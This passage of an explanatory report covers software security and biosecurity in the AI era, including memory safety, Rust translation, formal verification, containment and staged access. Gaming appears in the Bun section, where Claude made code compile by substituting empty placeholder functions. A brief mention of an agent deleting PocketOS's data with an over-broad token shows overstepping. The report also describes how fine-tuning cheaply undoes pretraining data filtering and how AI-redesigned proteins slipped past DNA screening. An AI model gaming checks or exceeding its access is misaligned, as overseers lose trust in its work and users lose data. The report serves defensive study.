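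Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, relays a Financial Times report in which Senator Mark Warner blamed US tech outages on the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank, attributes the failures at the banks and the NSA to patches, but gives no evidence and says that more facts are needed. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin instead blamed ageing computer systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that nothing so far indicated a link between the outages.

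Nobody has publicly shown that a security patch caused any of the four. The FAA's case fits Mullin's explanation best, since the agency reported instability in old telecommunications equipment. Microsoft's defect was months old, according to STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026), so a patch rushed out that week can't have introduced it, though an earlier update might have. The explanations from JPMorgan and the NSA are too brief to establish whether a patch was the cause.

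Operators are under pressure, whatever caused these outages. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security firm Qualys's count of more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each change might break something, that many changes will cause more failures even when nobody is careless.

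Operators could reduce that risk by rushing to patch only the flaws that attackers use. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counts 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1.4%) are known to have been exploited. But it is hard to know in time which flaws those are. CISA listed the PHP flaws as exploited on 26 October, and according to Dream, the attacks on firewalls had begun three days earlier.

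## Removing whole classes of software flaws and containing the rest

Patching removes one flaw at a time, but programmers can also write software in ways that prevent a whole class of flaws. The biggest such class is memory errors, which include both of October's PHP flaws. Memory errors account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical programs such as Chrome and Windows, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), a talk by a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Most of these programs use C or C++, older languages in which programmers manage memory by hand.

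### A memory error, and how Rust prevents it

Wallach's example is a short C program that checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes of memory for the user's input and stores a number called *success*, initially 0, next to them. The program copies the input into the eight bytes, compares it with the correct password, and changes *success* to 1 if they match. It then prints "Welcome!" if *success* is anything other than 0.

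The copying step doesn't check how long the input is. If the user types twelve characters, the first eight fill the space and the rest overwrite *success*. The comparison fails, but *success* is no longer 0, so the program lets the user in without the correct password. In larger programs, the same mistake can overwrite the record of which instruction comes next, letting an attacker run their own commands.

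Rust, a newer language, prevents this by storing the length of every list and piece of text and stopping a program that tries to write past the end. Rust also gives each piece of memory a single owner and frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use the memory after it has been freed. Languages such as Java also prevent most memory errors, but they track memory while the program runs, which makes them unsuitable for much of an operating system.

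This protection has limits. Stopping the program turns a possible break-in into a crash, which is usually better, but less clearly so in a power station. Wallach mentions that a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 began when a Rust program tried to read a value that didn't exist and stopped. Programmers can also mark code as *unsafe*, which lets them do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling C code. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed systems around the world, was in code written in Java, which is also memory-safe.

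### Android's shift to new languages

Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. The flaw counts for 2019 and 2022 come from ThreatDown, a security company, and those for 2024 from Google (2024). The share for 2022 comes from Google's 2022 report, and the latest figure from Vander Stoep (2025), *Rust in Android*.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
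|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Below 20% |

The number of memory-safety flaws fell by 84% in five years, so their falling share isn't just a result of other flaws becoming more common. But other flaws did not decline. If the counts and shares refer to the same set of vulnerabilities, Android's other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. Android grew over that time, and researchers may have looked harder for other flaws as memory errors became scarce.

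Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share still present after *t* years is

**e^(−t/λ)**

For Android and Chrome, λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has about one-seventh as many flaws per line as new code. A 2022 study of open-source projects suggests a slower decline, to a little under a third after five years.

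Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors a year to a project and each survives 2.5 years on average. The project contains about 250 at any time, of which only 34 are more than five years old. Rewriting the code older than five years would remove those 34. If the programmers instead wrote all new code in Rust and kept fixing the old code as before, the total would fall from 250 to 34 in five years without rewriting old code.

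Google's data on Rust itself are also encouraging. Vander Stoep reports one memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One flaw is a small sample, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but even six flaws would be only 1.2 per million lines. Rust also seems to save work, since Google's programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

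The argument for leaving old code alone is weaker outside companies like Google. Data on how long flaws last includes only flaws that somebody eventually found. AI models that can search old code with little effort may reveal that it was less safe than it looked. The number of flaws also declines only if somebody fixes them, and many widely used open-source components have only a few volunteers.

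### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, addresses those neglected components. It calls for a non-profit with tens of engineers that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of $100 million. The non-profit would pick the most important components, check that each translation behaves like the original, and help maintainers and users switch to it.

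IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. A vulnerability then costs $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion would mean removing about 74,000 of them, or 740 per million lines. That rate is close to Google's historical figure for C and C++, but old code should have fewer vulnerabilities per line. Adjusting for this with Google's ratios for five-year-old code, 3.4 and 7.4, reduces the saving to between $270 million and $590 million. The project would still pay for itself if the translations work and people use them.

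IFP's budget comes to $1 per line, which looked optimistic in August 2025. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. Since then, two large AI translations have cost less than IFP budgeted.

| Project | Cost per line |
|---|---|
| Industry estimate for a rewrite | $1,000 |
| Great Refactor budget | $1 |
| Bun, 535,496 lines | 31 cents |
| libgit2 and its command-line example, about 112,000 lines | 2 cents |

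The last two figures cover only the use of AI models, without anyone's salary, and the libgit2 translation didn't work properly at first.

### How the Bun translation worked

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved it to Rust using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the account is partly an advertisement, but it is unusually specific about what went wrong.

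Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude then went through the data structures to determine which part of the program owned each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

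The first attempt lasted about two minutes before the copies began interfering with one another's work. Later, Claude got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the instructions. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed in parallel. They then worked through the failing tests until Bun passed its whole test suite on six platforms, 11 days after the start. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

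He reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the programmers had put an action inside a debugging check. Zig always performed the action, but Rust leaves such checks out of released programs, so the released Rust version skipped the action. In another, the original code could write one place past the end of a list, and the Rust version stopped instead.

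About 4% of the new code is marked unsafe, mostly where it calls C or C++ libraries that Sumner didn't translate. The new code is widely used anyway. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it.

Bun had a big advantage over most of the Great Refactor's targets because its tests make over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. IFP wants components with few maintainers but enough tests to validate a translation, and there may not be many of those.

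### What other translations got wrong

DARPA started its own translation programme, TRACTOR, in June 2025. It aims to produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*. Six teams are taking part, and in early 2026 Wallach thought it was too early to say which was ahead. The first public test set had 150 C programs. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that the official report on it combines the teams' results, so outsiders can't compare results program by program.

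*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains how the programme's evaluators judge a translation. They run it on a set of inputs, some of which the teams haven't seen, and compare its output with the original's. They don't claim to prove that the two are equivalent. They also count operations that need unsafe code, but that count can mislead. One team produced a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did all the computation itself and never used the safe version.

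Intel has reported the most detailed results of any participant. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) report that their tool's translations passed every test for 75 of 80 small projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for 70 with GPT-5.4. They also translated libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, without using its tests. All of the resulting Rust code compiled and none of it was unsafe, but the command *git blame* crashed immediately. Getting that command to work took eight hours of a developer's time and $6.50 of AI use.

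The compiler ruled out memory errors in the translated code, but the code was still wrong. One cause of the crash was that the program compared two memory addresses, which is safe in Rust, when it should have compared the values stored there.

Tests can also miss mistakes. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined the published output of 11 AI translators by running each translation and its original on the same inputs. All 11 had released faulty translations. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the fault.

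Some of the mistakes are easy to spot once someone looks. One C function calculates n(2n − 1), so it returns 15 when n is 3, but the Rust version calculates n² and returns 9. In another case, a command that should print the last three bytes of a file prints the last three lines. Several of the systems are a year or two old, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but using a better model doesn't fix a check that never runs.

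*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust (2026)* compared automated translations of a set of basic Unix commands with a human-written version. The newer methods removed some unsafe code but often added other problems, including crashes and slower performance.

AI may also help with the shortage of tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. The tests exercised a median of 91% of the branches in each library's code, at a median cost of $4.20 per project. They guided translation about as well as tests written by experts. That weakens the objection that neglected components can't be translated safely, although these libraries were small.

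Cheap translation therefore looks realistic, and IFP was right to expect that checking would become the main bottleneck. Getting people to switch may be even harder than checking. Volunteers who know C would have to maintain Rust, and users would have to install the translated software. Users are often slow to update, and many PHP sites still run an outdated version of PHP. A translation removes most memory errors, but because it is new code, by Google's reasoning it may have more mistakes of other kinds than the old code it replaces.

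### Proving that a program is correct

A test checks a program on particular inputs, while formal verification proves something about every input in a chosen set. The function from Hassnain's study is simple enough to show how such a proof works.

The first step is to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do. Here, the function should return n(2n − 1) for any whole number n from 0 upwards.

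The second step is a *model*, a mathematical description of how the program runs. Suppose a programmer calculates the result with a loop that adds 4i − 3 for each i from 1 to n. In ordinary arithmetic this gives the right answer for any n. But the function stores its result in 32 bits, which can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647, and the result, n(2n − 1), exceeds that once n reaches 32,769. The programmer can see from the model that the specification can't be met for larger n, and so has to limit it to n from 0 to 32,768.

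The third step is the *proof*. Before the loop starts, the total is 0, which is correct for n = 0. Suppose the total is correct after i rounds, so it equals i(2i − 1). The next round adds 4(i + 1) − 3, and the new total is

**i(2i − 1) + 4i + 1 = 2i² + 3i + 1 = (i + 1)(2(i + 1) − 1)**

This is the correct value for i + 1, so the total is correct after every round. A program called a proof checker can confirm each step. No such proof exists for the faulty Rust version, which gives the right answer for inputs 0 and 1 but returns 4 instead of 6 for input 2.

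The proof still assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, the processor works as its manual describes, the proof checker is sound, and n(2n − 1) is the intended result.

### seL4 and the HACMS trials

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what the specification allows, which rules out memory errors among other things. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including the time to build tools, or about half a working day for each line of C. At the same rate, a system with 10 million lines would take 23,000 person-years.

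Testing found 16 defects in the C code before the proof, which found another 144. The proof initially left out the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. The researchers later extended it to the compiled program on some processors, and also proved that one program can't alter another's memory without permission.

DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, tested how well this works against attackers. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, who managed it, described the results in 2017. Professional hackers could break into an ordinary quadcopter drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software using verified components and languages that exclude memory errors. After that, the hackers couldn't take control of the drone, even with the source code.

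A later trial used Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. This time the engineers put seL4 underneath the existing software on the mission computer instead of rewriting everything, and ran the camera's software in a separate compartment. The hackers started with full control of that compartment, as if they had already broken in. They could crash the camera software but couldn't get out to interfere with the flight.

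These trials are strong evidence because the attackers had more access than a real attacker would normally start with. But a few weeks of failed attacks can't show that no attack exists, and the proof of seL4 doesn't cover the rest of the helicopter, so it wouldn't prevent someone from jamming the radio, for example.

### AI-assisted proof in 2026

If AI could write proofs, the cost per line might fall a great deal. Nobody would need to trust the AI's reasoning, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a blog post by Galois, which sells verification, argues that AI's recent progress in mathematics makes AI-written proofs practical and that defenders will lose if they only race to find flaws.

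Galois is now trying it on WireGuard, software that encrypts connections between computers, with the AI firm Math, Inc. and funding from the research organisation RAND. The plan, described in Galois' *High Voltage*, targets about 1,200 lines of code in the Linux kernel that perform WireGuard's handshake, in which two computers agree on encryption keys. At seL4's rate, the proof would take almost three person-years, but Galois hopes to finish it in days or weeks. Galois will use an established set of tools for proofs about C programs, while Math, Inc. will attempt the same proof in Lean, a newer system popular with mathematicians.

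The project is meant to produce either a proof that the WireGuard code follows its protocol and has no memory errors, or a list of the obstacles to proving this. WireGuard is a favourable case because its code is short and its protocol already has a precise description. Success would be impressive but wouldn't show that AI can verify a web browser.

AI may also produce valid proofs of the wrong thing. One system in Hassnain's study, VERT, used a verification tool to compare each Rust translation with a copy of the original. The tool recorded 90 passes, all without reaching the step that compared the two programs. The faulty n² function was among the translations that passed. A sensible precaution is to test whether the checking system rejects programs known to be wrong. Of the 34 translators that Hassnain surveyed, only Heimdall had done this.

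### What a proof leaves out

A correct program can still do harm if its specification allows it. Railway's software deleted PocketOS's data because it received a valid command with a valid token, so a proof that the software worked as specified would not have prevented the deletion. Defenders of formal verification reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the code, so people can review it more carefully. Careful review helps only if somebody thinks to ask the right question, such as whether a deletion should take effect immediately.

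Hardware is another gap, because attacks such as Spectre infer secret data from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do something. Wallach notes that translating every program into Rust wouldn't stop these attacks. Researchers can add timing to their models, but only the effects they know about. Proofs about software also can't prevent an employee from giving away a password.

Many programs have no specification. Wallach asks what it means for a translation to be equivalent when the old code is the only description of what the program should do. This problem is even harder for proposals to prove whole AI systems safe.

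The best response to the difficulty of fully specifying software is to prove something narrower. Engineers can specify that a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can specify everything the browser should do. Rust's compiler checks much of this automatically in safe code. This is a limited form of formal verification, but it takes little effort and millions of programs can use it. Another narrow property is separation. The engineers on Little Bird only had to prove that the kernel would keep the camera software in its compartment, not anything about the camera software itself.

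### Containing a breach

Containment limits what an attacker can reach through the flaws that remain. The oldest rule is *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this rule, every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. PocketOS's token broke the rule because it allowed far more than managing web domains.

Programmers can apply the same rule inside one program by splitting it into separate processes. A browser has to decode images from unvetted websites, and image decoders have a long history of memory errors. If the decoder runs in a process that can't open files or use the network, an attacker who takes it over gets very little and needs a second flaw to go further. Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, has a "Rule of 2" under which code may handle untrusted data, use a memory-unsafe language or run with high privileges,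 but never all three.

Containment also protected Android from the flaw in its Rust code. The flaw, in an image decoder's unsafe code, could have let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with areas that no program may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of corrupting other data. Google fixed the flaw before it reached a public release.

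But the second barrier adds little if it has a known flaw, especially if an AI agent can quickly look that flaw up. In October's attacks on firewalls, the attackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw that was already public.

On a larger scale, companies divide their networks so that a breach in one part doesn't expose the rest. In 2013, attackers used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of Target, an American retailer. From there they reached the payment terminals, which the contractor had no need to access, and took the details of about 40 million cards.

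The cascade model suggests that a network must be divided strictly to contain an attacker. Suppose a company splits its network into 20 parts, and an attacker in one part has a 5% chance of getting into each of the other 19. Each breached part then leads to 0.95 more breaches on average, which is close to the threshold where cascades keep growing. If the chance is 1%, the average falls to 0.19, and the expected total is only about 1.2 breached parts, including the first. A few forgotten connections can therefore undo most of the benefit, as can anything that reaches every part at once, such as an administrator's password or an automatic update.

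In 2018, Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser tried to measure the effect of containment within an operating system. Linux runs its file systems, network code and device drivers together in one large kernel, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole system. The researchers examined 115 critical Linux flaws and judged what each would have allowed if those components had run separately on a small kernel like seL4. About 96% would no longer have been critical, and 40% would have disappeared entirely.

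Heiser helped create seL4, and the study relies on the researchers' judgement rather than actual attacks. The result is still large enough to be persuasive about the average flaw. The remaining 4% matter more for bounding impact, because about five of the 115 flaws would have stayed critical, and an attacker who knew of one would look for it first.

Few comparable measurements exist for company networks, partly because companies rarely publish details of their breaches. The results from the Little Bird helicopter probably don't carry over directly. Its camera needed only a narrow connection to the rest of the helicopter, so the engineers could block almost everything else. An accounts department exchanges files and messages with the whole company, and an attacker can use any connection its staff need for their work.

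## Staged access to dangerous knowledge

Nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about high-risk biological data, which "can't be recalled" after reaching the open web. By contrast, a company that finds a forgotten connection in its network can close it, and operators can restart a grid after a blackout.

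Knowledge is also easy to copy. A laboratory might spend years measuring how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, and anyone could then copy the published results in seconds. In the cascade model, publication raises q, the chance that someone finds the trigger, for every potential attacker at once. As with a published exploit, it also raises gain, because the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the research.

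When nobody is sure how dangerous some material is, its owner has a reason to withhold it, because publication cannot be undone and they can still publish later. But the people who make vaccines or repair software often need the same knowledge as attackers. Staged access is a compromise that gives vetted users the material first.

### How a staged system works

The owner first classifies the material by how much it would add to what an attacker can already do. A fact in every textbook adds nothing, however alarming it sounds. The owner has to classify the material before release, and preferably before the research begins, so there is time to plan secure storage.

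The owner then sets tiers, each with its own conditions, which can limit both who gets the material and what they do with it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins. Anyone can send it requests, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download its weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training.

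The next step is to check users. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. The owner of a riskier resource might require an identity document or call the applicant's employer. The owner then logs what admitted users do, so that it can ask about unusual activity and investigators have records to start from after a leak.

Finally, the owner regularly reviews the classification. The details of a software flaw become less dangerous as people install the fix, and data on an obscure virus become urgently needed if it starts an epidemic. Without these reviews, material is likely to stay restricted long after the reason for restricting it has gone.

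### Biosecurity Data Levels

In 2025, after a conference marking 50 years since biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, built on that call by proposing restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data. (Axios reports that the 100 researchers endorsed the new framework, but they had endorsed only the earlier call.)

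A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) and suggests controls for each.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed |
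| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance |

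The technical controls get stricter with each level. BDL-1 data come with access logs, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and limits on how much a user can download in a given time. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy. From BDL-3 upwards, researchers work in a *trusted research environment*. They send in their programs instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England. A researcher could train an AI model there but couldn't take the weights away if the data were hazardous enough.

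A download limit is a resource cap, and a cap makes sense here. Training a model takes a lot of data, so the amount someone downloads is a rough guide to what they could do with it. The number of commands an agent sends is a much poorer guide to the harm it could do, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

The levels rest on the assumption that a model is good at what its data covered. Some evidence for this comes from Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that can infect human cells, which made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that functional data, which link a virus's genes to its behaviour, matter more than genomes alone. But they acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences only, and that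 the levels would need revision if this approach works widely. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt whether excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much.

The proposal covers only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind private companies, unlike many American research rules, which apply only to institutions that take government money.

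Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to personal judgement. They criticise existing policy for relying on scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, characteristics and amounts of data. Those lists would be an improvement, but writing them is most of the work of defining the levels.

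### The NTI framework for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. The framework covers AI tools rather than data, and it distinguishes between downloading a model and using it through an API, where the model stays on the host's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who can download the model | Who can use it through an API |
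|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
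| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At every level above the lowest, the API rule is one step looser than the download rule. A person who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, retrain it and pass it on. The host of an API can block suspicious requests or suspend a user. An API can also widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or much technical skill.

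The checks are fairly ordinary. At the first step, the host verifies an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who needs a reason for access may also have to show identification and evidence of scientific work, such as publications. For a specific project, the host checks documents such as a grant and contacts someone else at the institution.

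Managing access costs money. One organisation that Carter and Butchello interviewed, which has data and a tool for testing DNA screening, expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly pay legal fees for user agreements. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, says that promotion committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a real contribution. Academic laboratories develop many of these models, so this lack of incentive may keep a voluntary framework from spreading far unless funders or journals insist on it. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, says NTI plans to define the risk tiers more clearly and build a platform with partners to demonstrate managed access.

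### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't check who uses them. The alternative is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch.

The researchers first used an AI model to list key terms from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

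The test questions covered harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without multiple-choice options to compare. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then tried to undo the filtering by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on chosen material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

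Even an attack ten times as long would still be fairly short, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would cost about $50 in computing. Obtaining suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times as much as the computing. But an attacker could copy an existing collection, which is one reason to control access to data as well as models.

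Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. But a person who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it.

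Later work has made filtering more thorough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents reduced performance only to the level of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. Fine-tuning it to match an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much text as with filtering alone, though they tested this only on a model with a billion parameters.

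Results from actual biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on other tasks, and the difference grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79.

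The average drop in performance could also mislead a developer into thinking that the filter protected against viruses in general. One family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's drop in predicting viral sequences, and on another task some families showed almost no drop.

Filtering can therefore stop a casual user, but not someone with $100, some skill and the right data. Controlling the data would help with material that doesn't exist yet, but it would not have prevented the recovery Maiwald and colleagues demonstrated, because the proteins came from a public database.

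### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design for a dangerous organism does no harm until somebody builds it, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is. According to Carter and Butchello, staff often ask for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer.

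Customer checks matter because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff must then examine about 1,000 flagged orders, at most one of which is malicious. They can rarely tell from the sequence alone whether an order is malicious, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

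Screening used to rely mainly on sequence similarity, but AI tools can redesign a protein to have a different sequence and much the same predicted shape. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues in a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that they had used such tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Four screening programs missed many of the variants.

The researchers treated this like a software flaw, telling the screening companies privately and working with them on a fix before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants that looked most likely to work. The team put the riskiest data and code under tiered access, run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, so the study is an example of a staged release.

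The fix was fast and effective, but 97% is an average, and an attacker would look for designs among the remaining 3%. The study was also done entirely on computers, so it didn't test whether the variants would actually work. If few would, the 3% overstates the danger, and an attacker would need a laboratory to find out which ones work.

At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor the EU had a general law that required DNA companies to screen orders. Many companies screened voluntarily, which put them at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't pay for screening. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission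 proposed compulsory screening as part of its Biotech Act, which takes effect only if the European Parliament and member states adopt it.

### Vetted access to AI models

A general-purpose AI model can explain dangerous material as well as store it, so developers train models to refuse some questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tests how well 52 models choose which questions to refuse. Experts wrote 542 questions: 249 that a model should refuse for everyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer.

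The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the questions in the first two groups, and the most cautious refused nearly all. Every model answered at least 75% of the harmless questions, and many answered all of them. Good safeguards therefore don't have to make a model useless to biologists. But no model with public weights refused even half of the dangerous questions. SecureBio concludes that the best safeguards on closed models offer little security if capable open models will answer instead.

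A defender looking for a security flaw asks an AI model much the same questions as an attacker, so to limit access to hacking skills, developers have to decide who can use a model more than which questions it will answer. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing by giving partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks the identity of security professionals before letting them use its models for work the models might otherwise refuse.

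On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on such releases. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports on a panel discussion held the next day. It describes a 30-day government review before AI companies can share new models with trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out an approval process like the one for medicines.

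Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, told the panel that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not for defenders to respond to them. The review also delays the partners if they can't start work until it ends. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank, estimated that China was three to six months behind. If he is right, that delay uses up between a sixth and a third of the lead.

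The panel's main complaint was about who gets access. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast, a large internet provider, objected to AI companies making these decisions privately, since they could leave out organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. He wanted a public and transparent process. Another speaker, Jay Harmon, said small and rural telecom companies were especially exposed.

Opening the programmes to everyone wouldn't solve this because, as Garg acknowledged, an organisation has to run the model, check what it finds, decide what to fix first and install the fixes, and many small operators can't. They would probably gain more from fixes to the software they share with everyone else. But those fixes arrive slowly, as Glasswing's backlog shows, and nobody else will check a rural operator's own equipment and settings. A shared security team with access to the models could check them for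 many operators at once.

### Leaks, delays and unfair exclusion

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose each of *n* users has a chance *p* of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

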